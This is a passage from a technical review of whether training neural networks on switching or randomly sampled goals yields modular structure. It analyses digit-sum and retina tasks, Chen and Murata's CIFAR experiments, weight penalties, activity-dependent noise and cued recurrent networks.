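Lowering the threshold reduces the error as fast as raising the left detector's output does. But the left half contains no object, so raising that output damages the detector. Gradient descent therefore starts to damage the left detector while it lowers the threshold, unless the detector's units are in a flat part of their response. How much damage remains depends on how soon the threshold reaches its new value. An evolutionary algorithm can change the threshold alone, with one mutation.

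### Randomly sampled varying goals

The team proposed a remedy for tuning, called randomly sampled modularly varying goals. Each new goal comes from a large set of goals with the same subgoals, so the network rarely or never trains on the same goal twice and cannot become tuned to one particular switch. The team hoped that only modular solutions would still do well, but thought the network might fail to converge.

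The retina task has too few goals for this. There are 16 logical functions of $L$ and $R$, and only ten depend on both. The team suggested using pairs of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, instead. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, would receive two digits, $x$ and $y$, and output a single number. The starting goal would be $x+y$. After every fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data), the goal would change to $ax+by$ with new real numbers $a$ and $b$.

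The subgoals are to recognise the two digits. The network would receive no task cue, so it could learn about $a$ and $b$ only from its errors. The team suggested a fixed goal of the form $ax+by$ as the control. They proposed training with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, until the training error reached zero, and then computing a modularity score from the sizes of the filters.

There is reason to expect switching goals to have some effect. A network trained only on $x+y$ need not distinguish a 3 and a 5 from two 4s, because both pairs add up to 8. If the same hidden layer must also be used to compute $2x-y$, it has to distinguish them. The two answers add up to $3x$, so together they determine both digits. The same is true of any two goals whose coefficient pairs $(a,b)$ are not multiples of each other. A hidden layer used for many such goals must therefore carry information about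 each digit, but not necessarily in separate units.

### Solutions that mix the subgoals

Suppose the last hidden layer of a retina network has two units, one holding $L+R$ and the other $L-R+1$. Both units depend on both halves of the picture. Adding 1 keeps the second unit's value from falling below zero, so a ReLU would leave it unchanged.

| Object on left ($L$) | Object on right ($R$) | First unit ($L+R$) | Second unit ($L-R+1$) |
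|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

AND is true when the first unit exceeds 1.5, and OR is true when it exceeds 0.5, so the network can switch between the two goals by changing only the bias of the output unit, which sets the threshold. Mixing the halves doesn't make adaptation harder here, because a network with separate units for $L$ and $R$ needs the same change. Its output unit also adds $L$ and $R$ and compares the sum with 1.5 or 0.5.

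Neither goal uses the second unit, but it would be useful if more goals were added. "An object on the left and none on the right" is true when the second unit exceeds 1.5, and "an object on the left or none on the right" is true when it exceeds 0.5. Reversing the comparisons for these two functions and the two original goals gives four more. The two mixed units can compute eight of the ten logical functions that depend on both halves, each with a single threshold on a single unit. XOR and its opposite require another hidden unit, as they would if $L$ and $R$ were separate.

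Mixing $L$ and $R$ in the hidden units lowers the modularity score, Q. Consider just the units for $L$ and $R$, the two hidden units after them, and the output, with every connection at weight 1 or −1. If one hidden unit copies $L$, the other copies $R$, and both feed the output, the highest Q for any division of the network is 0.22. If both hidden units are mixed and only the first feeds the output, the highest Q is 0.08.

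The digit task has mixed solutions of the same kind. Let one hidden unit hold $h_1=x+y$ and another hold $h_2=x-y+9$. For digits from 0 to 9, both values lie between 0 and 18. Then for every $a$ and $b$,

$$ax+by=\frac{a+b}{2}\,h_1+\frac{a-b}{2}\,h_2-\frac{9(a-b)}{2}$$

A new goal requires only new output weights and a new output bias, while the weights that recognise the digits stay the same. For the goal $3x-5y$ and the digits 7 and 2, the hidden units hold 9 and 14, the output weights are −1 and 4, and the bias is −36. The output is $-9+56-36=11$, which equals $3\cdot7-5\cdot2$. If the next goal is $-2x+6y$, the weights become 2 and −4 and the bias becomes 36. The output for the same picture is then $18-56+36=-2$, which equals $-2\cdot7+6\cdot2$.

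These two hidden units are only one example. Let $M$ be any invertible two-by-two matrix, and let $c$ be a pair of constants large enough to keep both units above zero. If the hidden units compute $M$ times the column $(x,y)$ plus $c$, then output weights of $(a,b)M^{-1}$ and a suitable bias produce the right answer for every goal. The separate solution is the special case in which $M$ is diagonal.

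Randomly sampling goals therefore does not rule out mixed solutions on this task. The mixed network above can meet every possible goal by changing only its output weights, so it is as general as the separate one. Random sampling would work if mixed networks succeeded only by being tuned to a few particular switches, because they would then fail on new goals.

A network with the mixed units $x+y$ and $x-y$ need not adapt more slowly than one with separate units, either. If the two digits are independent and have equal variance, then $x+y$ and $x-y$ are uncorrelated and also have equal variance. Once the output bias has absorbed the averages, the error has the same curvature in every direction of the output weights, as it does with separate units. At the same learning rate, gradient descent on those weights then learns a new $a$ and $b$ at least as fast from the mixed units as from the separate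 ones.

Both examples assume that the network has already recognised the objects or digits. Recognition itself is nonlinear, and mixing the two halves may cause more problems there. A unit that combines pixels from both halves and then applies a threshold will respond to accidental combinations of left and right patterns, and later units have to cancel these responses. This favours keeping the halves separate in the early layers. But the same is true under a fixed goal, so it does not predict a difference between fixed and varying goals.

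Switching between AND and OR, or between values of $a$ and $b$, changes only how the network combines its subgoals. At most, this favours separating the layers that recognise things from the output that combines them. Changing the target patterns for the left half while keeping those for the right half would bear more directly on the division between left and right. A network with separate detectors would have to change only the weights into the left detectors, whereas a network whose units compute mixtures of $L$ and $R$ directly from the pixels would have to change the weights into all these units. Parter and colleagues made this kind of change in their circuits when they replaced one XOR with EQ.

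### A small test with gradient descent

A reader of the team's list of experiments tried the digit task and posted the results in reply. The reader placed two MNIST digits side by side in one image and trained a network with only two units in its second-to-last layer to minimise the mean squared error. Training lasted 100 epochs in both conditions. In the control, the goal was always $x+y$. In the other condition, it was $ax+by$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn at random every ten epochs from the nonzero integers between −8 and 8. For the last ten epochs, both $a$ and $b$ were 1, so both groups of networks finished on the same goal.

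This counts as randomly sampled varying goals. There are 256 possible pairs of $a$ and $b$, and a run used nine random draws before the final goal, so the chance that any pair came up twice was about 13 per cent. But nine switches are very few compared with the 5,000 in the evolution of Parter and colleagues' circuits.

To measure modularity, the reader kept one digit fixed, replaced the other with a random one, and recorded how much the activations changed. If $v$ and $w$ are the lists of activations before and after the replacement, the score is

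$$\frac{\|v-w\|}{\sqrt{\|v\|\,\|w\|}}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. If one part of the network handled only the left digit and another only the right, a new left digit would leave many activations unchanged. The reader therefore took a lower score as a sign of more modularity.

The score averaged 0.68 ± 0.02 under the fixed goal and 0.55 ± 0.05 under varying goals, about a fifth lower, with about four runs in each condition. The average for varying goals excludes one or two runs in which the network failed to predict anything. The reader concluded that varying goals have some effect, but was not satisfied with the measure.

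If the ranges are standard deviations over four runs, the difference between the averages is nearly five times its standard error, so random variation between runs is probably not the main problem. But leaving out the failed runs could bias the comparison, and it is less clear that the fall in the score has anything to do with modules.

The score can rate a mixed network as more modular than a separate one. Suppose the left digit changes from 7 to 2 while the right digit stays at 4. If the last hidden layer holds the two digits in separate units, its activations change from (7, 4) to (2, 4), which gives a score of 0.83. If it holds $x+y$ and $x-y+9$, they change from (11, 12) to (6, 7), which gives 0.58. The lower score makes the mixed layer look more modular, although both its units respond to the new digit and only one unit in the separate layer does.

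Much of this difference comes from the constant 9, which makes the activations larger without making them change more. Without such constants, the score does not distinguish separate units from rotated ones, since a rotation preserves all lengths and distances. The score could therefore fall just because training on varying goals led to larger constant activations.

No particular value of the score indicates complete separation, either. In a perfectly separate network whose two halves are equally active, the score is $\sqrt{1-c}$ if the replacement leaves the total activity unchanged, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between one half's activations for two different digits. A similarity of 0.54 gives a score of 0.68, and 0.70 gives 0.55. Both of the reader's averages could therefore come from perfectly separate networks. The score would be even harder to interpret for a convolutional network,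 because small filters keep the two sides of the image apart in the early layers whatever the goal.

Besides whether the goal switched, the two conditions also differed in the size of their targets. Under varying goals, $a^2$ and $b^2$ averaged 25.5, compared with 1 under the fixed goal, so the variance of the correct answers was about 25 times as large. Larger targets usually produce larger errors and, unless the optimiser compensates, larger weight changes. A fixed goal such as $5x-5y$ would control for this better, and it fits the comparison the team had suggested.

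Even with that control, the fixed goal would require only one number from the last hidden layer, while the varying goals together require two. A network trained to output $x+y$ and $x-y$ at the same time would also have to represent both digits, but without switching. The test did not include such a network, so an effect of having to represent both digits could be mistaken for an effect of switching. The test also had no condition in which the goals switched just as often but shared no subgoals. Its result is a reason to run a larger experiment with a better measure, but it is not evidence that gradient descent on varying goals produces separate modules.

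A larger experiment would also need to establish how modular these networks become under a fixed goal. Researchers reported in the 1990s that hidden layers trained by gradient descent tend to become fully distributed, without forming modules spontaneously. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) similarly states that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random sample of examples, tends not to find modular solutions even for modular tasks.

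Modules can appear without any switching if the experimenter removes weak or unnecessary connections. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) trained networks on fully specified digit tasks with fixed goals, then pruned them by deleting connections and looked for modules. One task was to classify two MNIST digits, and the networks had two to four hidden layers of 392, 784 or 1,568 units. Another task combined two digits from 0 to 7 in several stages, and the method looked for two modules tied to the separate inputs and three tied to the outputs. The paper reports how often the method found these modules at each network depth. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) also includes arithmetic on digit pairs, with penalties that favour sparse connections during training. If a switching experiment prunes its networks or penalises their weights, those steps alone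 may therefore have produced any separate digit modules.

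## Convolutional networks on image classes, and the part played by weight penalties

The digit test used an indirect score, but Chen and Murata (2020), in *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, trained a larger network on photographs and computed Q directly. They found a higher Q when goals switched than when one goal stayed fixed, which is the most direct positive claim about gradient descent. But their switching runs also shrank the weights slightly after every epoch, and a weight penalty can raise Q by itself.

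### Airplanes and trucks

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Chen and Murata made yes-or-no tasks out of it. Under one goal the network decided whether an image showed an airplane, and under the other whether it showed a truck. When the goal switched, only the labels changed. The network received no cue about the current goal and used the same two output units for both. Since only one image in ten shows an airplane, they weighted the training examples so that "yes" and "no" counted equally.

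The network had four convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, and it learned by plain stochastic gradient descent on batches of 32 images. The goal switched after every epoch, or about 1,560 gradient steps, and training lasted 600 epochs. At each switch, Chen and Murata also multiplied every filter weight by 0.99. They regard this as a kind of weight decay, and note that Kashtan and Alon's method also penalised networks with too many components. The control network learned only the airplane goal, without the multiplication by 0.99.

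To compute Q, they treated each channel as a unit. A channel is one of the parallel maps in a layer, such as the red part of the input or the responses of one filter across the picture. They measured the strength of the connection between two channels by the variance of the filter weights that link them, adjusted for layer size. They then used the Louvain method, a standard search algorithm, to look for the best division of the 195 channels into modules. They left the fully connected layers out of Q, although these layers combine the features into an answer and so are probably where the two goals differ most.

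| Goals | Q with switching and penalty | Q with fixed goal, no penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, truck | 0.2041 | 0.1865 | 0.0176 |
| Bird, dog | 0.2203 | 0.1856 | 0.0347 |
| Vehicles, household furniture (from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes) | 0.2193 | 0.1982 | 0.0211 |

Ten untrained networks had an average Q of 0.1424 ± 0.0018. Training on the airplane goal alone therefore raised Q by 0.044, and switching with the penalty added another 0.018. By Béna and Goodman's formula, Q would also rise by about 0.018 in a network of two equal modules if the density of links between the modules fell from 46 to 42 per cent of the density inside them.

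Chen and Murata also tried switching among two, four, six or eight classes. Q tended to rise with the number of goals, while accuracy fell. All these runs switched goals every epoch. *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*, a conference paper by the same two researchers, covers switching intervals.

### Single runs and different learning rates

Each trained network in the table comes from a single run. Chance probably doesn't fully explain the three differences, because they are all in the same direction and the fixed-goal networks for airplanes and birds have almost the same Q. But another control network, which learned trucks for 100 epochs and then airplanes for 600, reached a Q of 0.1933, which is 0.0068 above the network that learned only airplanes. Chen and Murata describe these two values as close.

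The difference in learning rate is a bigger problem. The switching run used 0.1 and the control used 0.07, because the fixed-goal network's gradients exploded at 0.1. Later in the paper, Chen and Murata trained fixed-goal networks at 0.01. Q was 0.2339 for airplanes and 0.2336 for dogs, higher than in any of the three switching networks in the table. On CIFAR-100 too, the fixed-goal network at the lower rate had a higher Q than the switching network, 0.2563 against 0.2193.

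For the airplane goal, lowering the learning rate from 0.07 to 0.01 raised Q by 0.047, nearly three times the effect of switching and the penalty together. If Q falls steadily as the learning rate rises, the mismatch in rates in the main comparison put the switching network at a disadvantage, and equal rates would have shown a larger effect. But the trend may not continue up to 0.1, where fixed-goal training became unstable. A convincing comparison would require training both the switching and fixed-goal networks at several rates.

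### The penalty-only control

Chen and Murata also trained a network on the airplane goal alone while multiplying its filters by 0.99 after every epoch, and its Q was 0.1995. This weight penalty thus accounts for about three quarters of the difference in Q between the switching network and the original control. The remaining 0.0046 is smaller than the difference between the two fixed-goal airplane networks trained without a penalty. Chen and Murata conclude that the penalty alone cannot produce the result of switching, but for Q the evidence is too weak to support this.

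The control shows that a penalty can raise Q without any switching. Chen and Murata report no run with switching but no penalty, so we can't tell from their experiments what switching does on its own. They also report no penalty-only Q for the bird-and-dog or CIFAR-100 experiments, where the difference was larger.

The size of the penalty's effect varies too much to subtract it from the switching result. At the learning rate of 0.01, shrinking all the filters raised Q from 0.2339 to 0.2694 on airplanes, but only from 0.2336 to 0.2343 on dogs. The same factor also means a different penalty at a different learning rate. If $S$ is the number of steps per epoch and $\eta$ the learning rate, multiplying by 0.99 once per epoch is roughly equivalent to adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the error, with

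$$\lambda\approx\frac{0.01}{S\eta}$$

With about 1,560 steps per epoch, $\lambda$ is $6.4\times10^{-5}$ at a rate of 0.1 and ten times as large at 0.01.

Multiplying all filters by the same number leaves Q unchanged because the common factor cancels, so the penalty's effect on Q must come from the training that follows. A weight that no gradient reinforces shrinks to $0.99^{600}$, or 0.24 per cent, of its initial size over the run, while training keeps restoring the weights used for the task. The penalty therefore nearly eliminates the random weights left over from initialisation. Those weights spread connections evenly across the network, so removing them could raise Q under any goal.

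Switching goals may change how much the weight penalty shrinks the weights. Each switch makes many of the network's current answers wrong, so the gradients stay large and can rebuild weights that the penalty has shrunk. This is another reason why the penalty's effect under a fixed goal may not predict its effect under switching goals.

### Image classes as goals

Unlike the retina goals, with their left and right halves, airplane and truck detection have no explicit subgoals for the modules to match. Chen and Murata argue that realistic images share features like edges and curves, and that goals in real data neither share exact subgoals nor vary at random. Their argument is reasonable, but the lack of explicit subgoals makes the experiment a looser test of modularly varying goals. Chen and Murata also did not examine what each module responds to.

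The two goals also conflict less than the original ones. Their labels differ only for airplanes and trucks, a fifth of the images. A network that output "yes" for both classes and classified the rest correctly would be right on 90 per cent of the images under either goal, without changing at a switch. No single logic circuit in the 2005 work could average more than 75 per cent accuracy over its two goals. The image network is therefore under less pressure to keep some parts and rewire others.

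The experiment also did not include a condition with equally frequent switches between unrelated goals. Such a condition could use the same images but assign the "yes" labels at random, separately for each goal. If Q rose as much as it did with real classes, shared image features would not be the cause of the rise.

### Learning a new class

Chen and Murata then trained the networks for 50 epochs on a class that had not been a goal, either cats or ships. The network that had switched between airplanes and trucks learned both classes faster than the fixed-goal and penalty-only networks did. Its advantage over the fixed-goal network was larger for cats. Training on more goals generally helped, but networks that had switched between only airplanes and one other class (deer, dogs or horses) learned ships more slowly than the network trained on airplanes alone.

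Training on several classes could explain this without modules. A network that has learned to recognise dogs has features that are useful for cats, and the network with eight goals had trained on every CIFAR-10 class except cats and ships. Joint training on the same classes would show whether the benefit comes from the classes or from switching between them, but Chen and Murata did not try it. Their network that learned trucks and then airplanes learned cats no faster than the airplane network, but it may have forgotten trucks by then.

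They suggest that the switching network adapts quickly because it preserves the links inside modules and changes those between them. After it learned a new class, the links inside modules did correlate more strongly with their old values. However, the search for modules tends to put strong links inside them, and strong links keep a higher correlation even if training disturbs every link equally. If a group of weights has variance $s^2$ and training adds independent changes with variance $d^2$, the correlation between old and new weights is

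$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+d^2}}$$

With $d^2=1$, this is 0.89 for a group with variance 4 and 0.71 for a group with variance 1. The pattern is not guaranteed, since it reversed in one fixed-goal network with the penalty on every link, but it is only weak evidence that training protects modules as such.

In the second half of the paper, Chen and Murata kept the airplane goal fixed, searched for modules every ten epochs, and after each epoch multiplied only the links between modules by 0.99. In their best version, this raised Q to 0.5506, which is unsurprising because the procedure shrinks the links that lower Q. These networks learned cats and ships faster than the fixed-goal network, but more slowly than the switching networks, whose Q was less than half as high. The comparison is loose because the learning rates differed, but it gives a further reason to doubt that modularity is the main cause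 of fast learning. If it were, the more modular networks should have learned faster than the switching networks.

### Penalties without switching

Other experiments show how much penalties can do when the goals never switch. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained a feedforward network with three hidden layers of 300 units on five rules at once. The network took a pair of seven-bit numbers, $a$ and $b$, and had separate output units for $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. They used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight.

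Shi and colleagues estimated how much each rule's output would change if they removed a single weight. Let $p_r$ be the share of that weight's total effect that falls on rule $r$. The weight's specialisation is

$$z=\frac{\sum_r p_r^2-\frac15}{1-\frac15}$$

The value $z$ is 1 if a weight affects only one rule, 0.375 if it affects two rules equally, and 0 if it affects all five equally. The score $M$ is the average of $z$ over the important weights, where weights with larger effects count more.

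After 5,000 epochs without a penalty, the median $M$ over 30 runs was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the three successive hidden-layer weight matrices. A weak L1 penalty raised the second and third medians to 0.440 and 0.481. A penalty five times as strong raised the third to 0.883, the score of a weight that has about 95 per cent of its effect on one rule. Doubling that penalty brought no further increase. The first matrix remained weakly specialised at every strength, so the rules continued to share the early processing.

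An L2 penalty with the same coefficient produced less specialisation in the deeper layers. Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the two penalties act on weights near zero. L1 pulls on a small weight as hard as on a large one and can remove it completely, while the pull of L2 fades as the weight shrinks. The strength of the penalty may also matter. At the same coefficient, L1 pulls ten times as hard as L2 on a weight of 0.05, so a larger L2 coefficient might reduce the difference in specialisation.

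The rotated linear network described earlier shows another difference between the penalties. If two layers pass two inputs straight through, their absolute weights sum to 4. If the hidden layer mixes the inputs by a 45-degree rotation, the sum is 5.7. L1 therefore favours the separate network even if nothing else in training does, while the L2 penalty is the same for both.

However, $M$ does not measure the kind of module that Kashtan and Alon found. Modularly varying goals are supposed to produce parts that several goals share, but $M$ is higher for parts that serve only one goal. For example, a perfect detector for the left half of the retina serves the AND goal and the OR goal equally, so a version of $M$ for two goals would give the detector's weights a score of 0.

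Another test by Shi and colleagues bears more directly on shared parts. They extracted the subnetworks for addition and multiplication and fed the output of one into the other, without retraining. The combination computed $a(a+b)$, and with the two stronger L1 penalties it was at least as accurate as the full network. Joint training can therefore produce parts that work in a new combination. The combination also worked without a penalty, although the subnetworks were then much larger.

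In the version with pairs of handwritten digits, subnetworks again did better on their own rule than on the others. All those networks had the L1 penalty, so the experiment does not show how much the penalty contributed. It also tested for weights specific to each rule, not for separate detectors for the left and right digits.

A penalty can also produce modules that match parts of the problem more visibly. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, to train small networks to move through grid worlds. They gave each unit a position, penalised long connections more than short ones, and periodically moved units to positions that reduced the penalty on their connections. The networks developed separate modules for movement along different axes. Removing either the distance weighting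 or the relocation of units made the networks less modular.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to reach the correct key of two. Both movement modules kept using the input that identified the key, even under the strongest penalty, because the task required it. As the penalty grew, average performance fell moderately in all the tasks. An experiment that compares switching with a penalty should therefore report accuracy as well as modularity.

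Evidence from ordinary image classification is less consistent. *Clustering units in neural networks* found that L1 had a surprisingly weak effect, similar to that of L2, possibly because both made the weights about equally sparse. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that L1 and L2 made networks easier to divide before pruning, but less divisible relative to shuffled copies, which have the same weights in random positions. A penalty can thus raise a modularity score by making the weights more uneven, without arranging the strong ones into groups. Chen and Murata did not compare their networks with shuffled copies, so more uneven weights may explain some of their increase in Q.

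### Noise that grows with activity

Noise during training can also produce modules under a fixed goal, but the type of noise matters. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete gave a network four inputs and four outputs, where each output had to be a different nonlinear function of its own input, so the task had four independent parts. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units, fully connected at the start.

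During training, Qian and colleagues added random noise to the hidden units, with variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$, where $h$ is a unit's activity. With $\alpha=0$, the noise is additive and doesn't depend on activity. With $\alpha=1$, its variance is proportional to activity, as in the Poisson-like firing of neurons. With $\alpha=2$, its standard deviation is proportional to activity. The network stayed mixed when trained with additive noise or no noise, but with $\alpha=1$ or 2 its connections formed four groups, one for each part of the task.

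The reason lies in the error that the noise causes. For a single hidden layer, the expected extra squared error is

$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_i |h_i|^\alpha\sum_j w_{ji}^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise strength and $w_{ji}$ is the weight from hidden unit $i$ to output $j$. If $\alpha=0$, the activity drops out and only the sum of squared weights remains. Additive noise is therefore equivalent to an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights, which does not distinguish separate units from rotated ones. If $\alpha$ is greater than 0, strong outgoing weights cost more when they come from a highly active unit.

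A small example shows why this favours separation. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are independent, lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and must both appear at the output. One network uses the hidden units $x$ and $y$. Another uses $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y+1)/\sqrt2$, where the 1 again keeps the second unit from falling below zero. The outgoing squared weights of each unit add up to 1 in both networks. The average extra error, in units of $\sigma^2$, is then:

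| Noise | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Additive ($\alpha=0$) | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson-like ($\alpha=1$) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Multiplicative ($\alpha=2$) | 0.67 | 1.17 |

The mixed network is at a disadvantage because it needs a constant to keep its second unit positive. A linear network does not need the constant, so a rotation leaves its sum of squared activities unchanged, and multiplicative noise favors neither the mixed nor the modular solution. This agrees with Qian and colleagues' simulations, in which a linear network remained mixed under multiplicative noise.

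They also replaced the noise with a penalty of the same form as $\Delta L$, summed over the layers, and again obtained modules. An L2 penalty did not produce modules. The effect was weaker with tanh and sigmoid units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, than with ReLU units. A retina network with tanh or sigmoid units would be closer to the 2005 networks, which used threshold-like units, but may therefore be harder to make modular by this method. The number of training examples needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs.

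Dropout is one of the kinds of noise that favour modules. If training sets a unit with activity $h$ to zero with probability $p$, the average squared disturbance is $ph^2$, which has the same form as multiplicative noise. Qian and colleagues obtained modular connections with a dropout probability of only 0.05. Chen and Murata's network used 0.25 after its pooling layers and 0.5 after its first fully connected layer. Because Chen and Murata used dropout in every condition, it does not explain the difference between conditions. But it may have raised Q in all of them, and they did not test whether switching would have the same effect without it.

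Dropout can raise a network's modularity score without separating its functions better. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, dropout raised the score more than L1 or L2 did, while the number of clusters hardly changed. The paper attributes this to redundancy, with units within a cluster becoming near copies of one another. Researchers should therefore check what the modules do before crediting dropout or goal switching with separating subgoals.

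### Network size and separable inputs

Even with suitable goals, a large network may face little pressure to specialise. Béna and Goodman's two-module networks had to output one of two digits, depending on whether the digits had the same parity (both odd or both even). If each module handles one digit, it only needs to send the other module that digit's parity.

When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised when they were too small for either to recognise both digits alone. When each module saw only its own digit, the number of links between the modules mattered most. At Q = 0.4, a ninth of the possible links were present, or about 69 in each direction for modules of 25 units. The task needs far fewer, which helps explain why specialisation was weak even at this level.

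Specialisation also required separable inputs. Béna and Goodman varied how often the two digits were the same, and found that a strong association between them prevented specialisation. If one digit can be inferred from the other, a module gains nothing by ignoring either. Specialisation was stronger when the two inputs were letters from separate sets, so that learning to read one was less useful for reading the other.

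Chen and Murata's experiment is unfavourable to specialised modules by both criteria. Airplane and truck detection use the same pictures and many of the same features, and a network designed for ten classes has plenty of capacity for one yes-or-no question. A null result in such a network would be little evidence about smaller ones. Béna and Goodman did not switch goals and left varying environments to future work, so it remains unknown whether scarce resources would make switching more effective. Repeating a switching experiment at several network sizes would test this.

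### Separating switching from penalties

An experiment needs four conditions to isolate the effect of switching: fixed and switching goals, each with and without a weight penalty. Chen and Murata's airplane experiment includes three of them.

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.1865 | 0.1995 |
| Switching goals | Not reported | 0.2041 |

Switching changes Q by 0.0046 with the penalty and by $X-0.1865$ without it, where $X$ is the missing Q. If $X$ were about 0.191, switching would add the same amount in both cases. If it were about 0.1865, switching would increase Q only in combination with the penalty. If it were about 0.204, switching alone could produce the whole increase, and the penalty would add nothing once the goals switched. The published values are compatible with all three possibilities.

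Clune and colleagues' retina experiments tested evolution with fixed and switching goals, each with and without a connection cost, and found that switching and connection cost each raised Q. In the two-dimensional linear model with orthogonal inputs, gradient descent from zero weights gives a Q of 0 under a fixed goal and about 0.5 under alternating goals, with or without a small L2 penalty. Switching alone accounts for the increase in that model, but the model has no hidden layer and its goals share a modular solution.

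No published experiment appears to have trained a network with hidden layers by gradient descent under all four conditions. Shi and colleagues, Qian and colleagues, and Soligo and colleagues studied penalties or noise without switching goals. The small digit test compared a fixed goal with varying goals, apparently without a penalty, but it used a different score, so its result cannot fill the gap in the table.

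*Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) reports a related result for tasks that arrive in blocks, as they do under switching goals. Gradient descent trains both the weights and a set of gates that control them. The weights form modules for tasks or subtasks when the gates are non-negative, bounded and faster to change than the weights. Fast gates protect earlier learning, and specialised weights help the gates change faster. This shows that switching can lead to specialised weights if the network can select among them. The experiment is not a version of the missing condition, because an ordinary feedforward network has no such gates.

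The four conditions would require little beyond Chen and Murata's existing setup. In both penalised conditions, the penalty should have the same coefficient and act at every gradient step, so that it does not depend on when the goal switches. All four conditions should use the same set of learning rates and be run at least once without dropout. Repeating the design with an L1 penalty would also be worthwhile, since an L2 penalty may have little effect on how the computation is divided among hidden units.

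The effects are small, so the experiment needs many runs. If the two fixed-goal airplane networks without a penalty are treated as ordinary repeats, their difference of 0.0068 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.005. On that very rough estimate, detecting a difference of 0.0046 with 80 per cent probability would take about 17 runs per condition. Detecting an equally large change in the effect of switching when the penalty is added would take about twice as many runs per condition.

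## Recurrent networks and networks that are told the task

Most of the networks described so far pass signals once from input to output. A recurrent network also feeds its activity back into itself, which lets it hold a stimulus in memory or accumulate evidence over time. Neuroscientists have trained recurrent networks on large sets of tasks with common parts, which makes these networks good candidates for showing an effect of modularly varying goals. But nearly all of them receive a task cue, an input that specifies the current goal, which removes much of the reason to expect switching to have an effect.

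### Backpropagation through time

A simple recurrent network updates its hidden activity $h_t$ at every time step $t$:

$$h_t=\phi(Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t+b),\qquad y_t=Vh_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $y_t$ is the output and $\phi$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU or tanh. The matrix $W$ connects the hidden units to one another, while $U$ and $V$ connect them to the inputs and outputs.

To train the network, a program runs it through a whole trial and stores the activity at every step. The program then treats the trial as a feedforward network with one layer per time step, in which all layers have the same weights, and applies ordinary backpropagation from the last step to the first. This is backpropagation through time. If $e_t$ is the output error at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the total input to the hidden units, the error signal for those units is

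$$\delta_t=\phi'(a_t)\odot\left(V^{\mathsf T}e_t+W^{\mathsf T}\delta_{t+1}\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term in the brackets comes from the current output and the second from all later outputs. The slope of the error $E$ for the recurrent weights adds up over the trial:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial W}=\sum_t\delta_t\,h_{t-1}^{\mathsf T}$$

This sum matters for modularity because a recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step, so a weight change that improves its memory late in a trial also alters how it processes the stimulus at the start. A feedforward network can recognise a pattern in one layer and combine the results in another, with different weights. Separate groups of units would reduce the interference in a recurrent network, but so would separate patterns of activity across the same units.

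A recurrent network can also change its behaviour without changing its weights. If its activity carries over from trial to trial and it receives the correct answers as input, it may infer the current goal from recent trials and use its memory of that goal as a cue. Testing uncued switching therefore requires resetting the activity before each trial or leaving the correct answers out of the input.

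### How a task cue changes the experiment

*Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* includes a typical cued task. The network receives signals about the motion and colour of a set of dots, and a cue that indicates which of the two to use. The same dots can require different answers under different cues, but the network can give all of them with a single set of weights.

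A cue would change the retina task in the same way. Let the cue $c$ be 0 when the goal is AND and 1 when it is OR. The earlier sum for the output then gains one term:

$$s=L+R+vc-\theta$$

Here $v$ is the weight from the cue, and $L$, $R$ and the threshold $\theta$ are defined as before. With $v=1$ and $\theta=1.5$, the network solves both goals without having to change any weight when the goal switches.

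Gradient descent can find this solution by alternating between the goals. Suppose the detectors for $L$ and $R$ are already in place, only $\theta$ and $v$ can change, and each phase lasts until the effective threshold, $\theta-vc$, reaches 1.5 for AND or 0.5 for OR.

| Phase | Goal | $\theta$ without a cue | $\theta$ with a cue | $v$ with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AND | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
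| 2 | OR | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | AND | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | OR | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | AND | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 6 | OR | 0.5 | 1.375 | 0.875 |

Without a cue, the threshold moves by a full unit at every switch, however long training lasts. With a cue, the first change to OR still requires a full unit, but the second requires half a unit and the third a quarter. The cue weight keeps its value from OR training because its input is zero while the network trains on AND. The cue gives AND and OR a common solution, which they otherwise lack. Training follows the same alternating projections as in the linear model, with lines that cross at 45 degrees.

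A cue doesn't prevent forgetting at first. Phase 2 moves $\theta$ from 1.5 to 1, which spoils part of the AND solution. But the damage shrinks with each round, and so does any advantage of a network that needs few changes when the goal switches. Once a cued network has learned all the goals, it can alternate between them without forgetting, even if it mixes its subgoals completely. Any remaining pressure towards modules comes from having to store several solutions at once, and joint training creates the same pressure.

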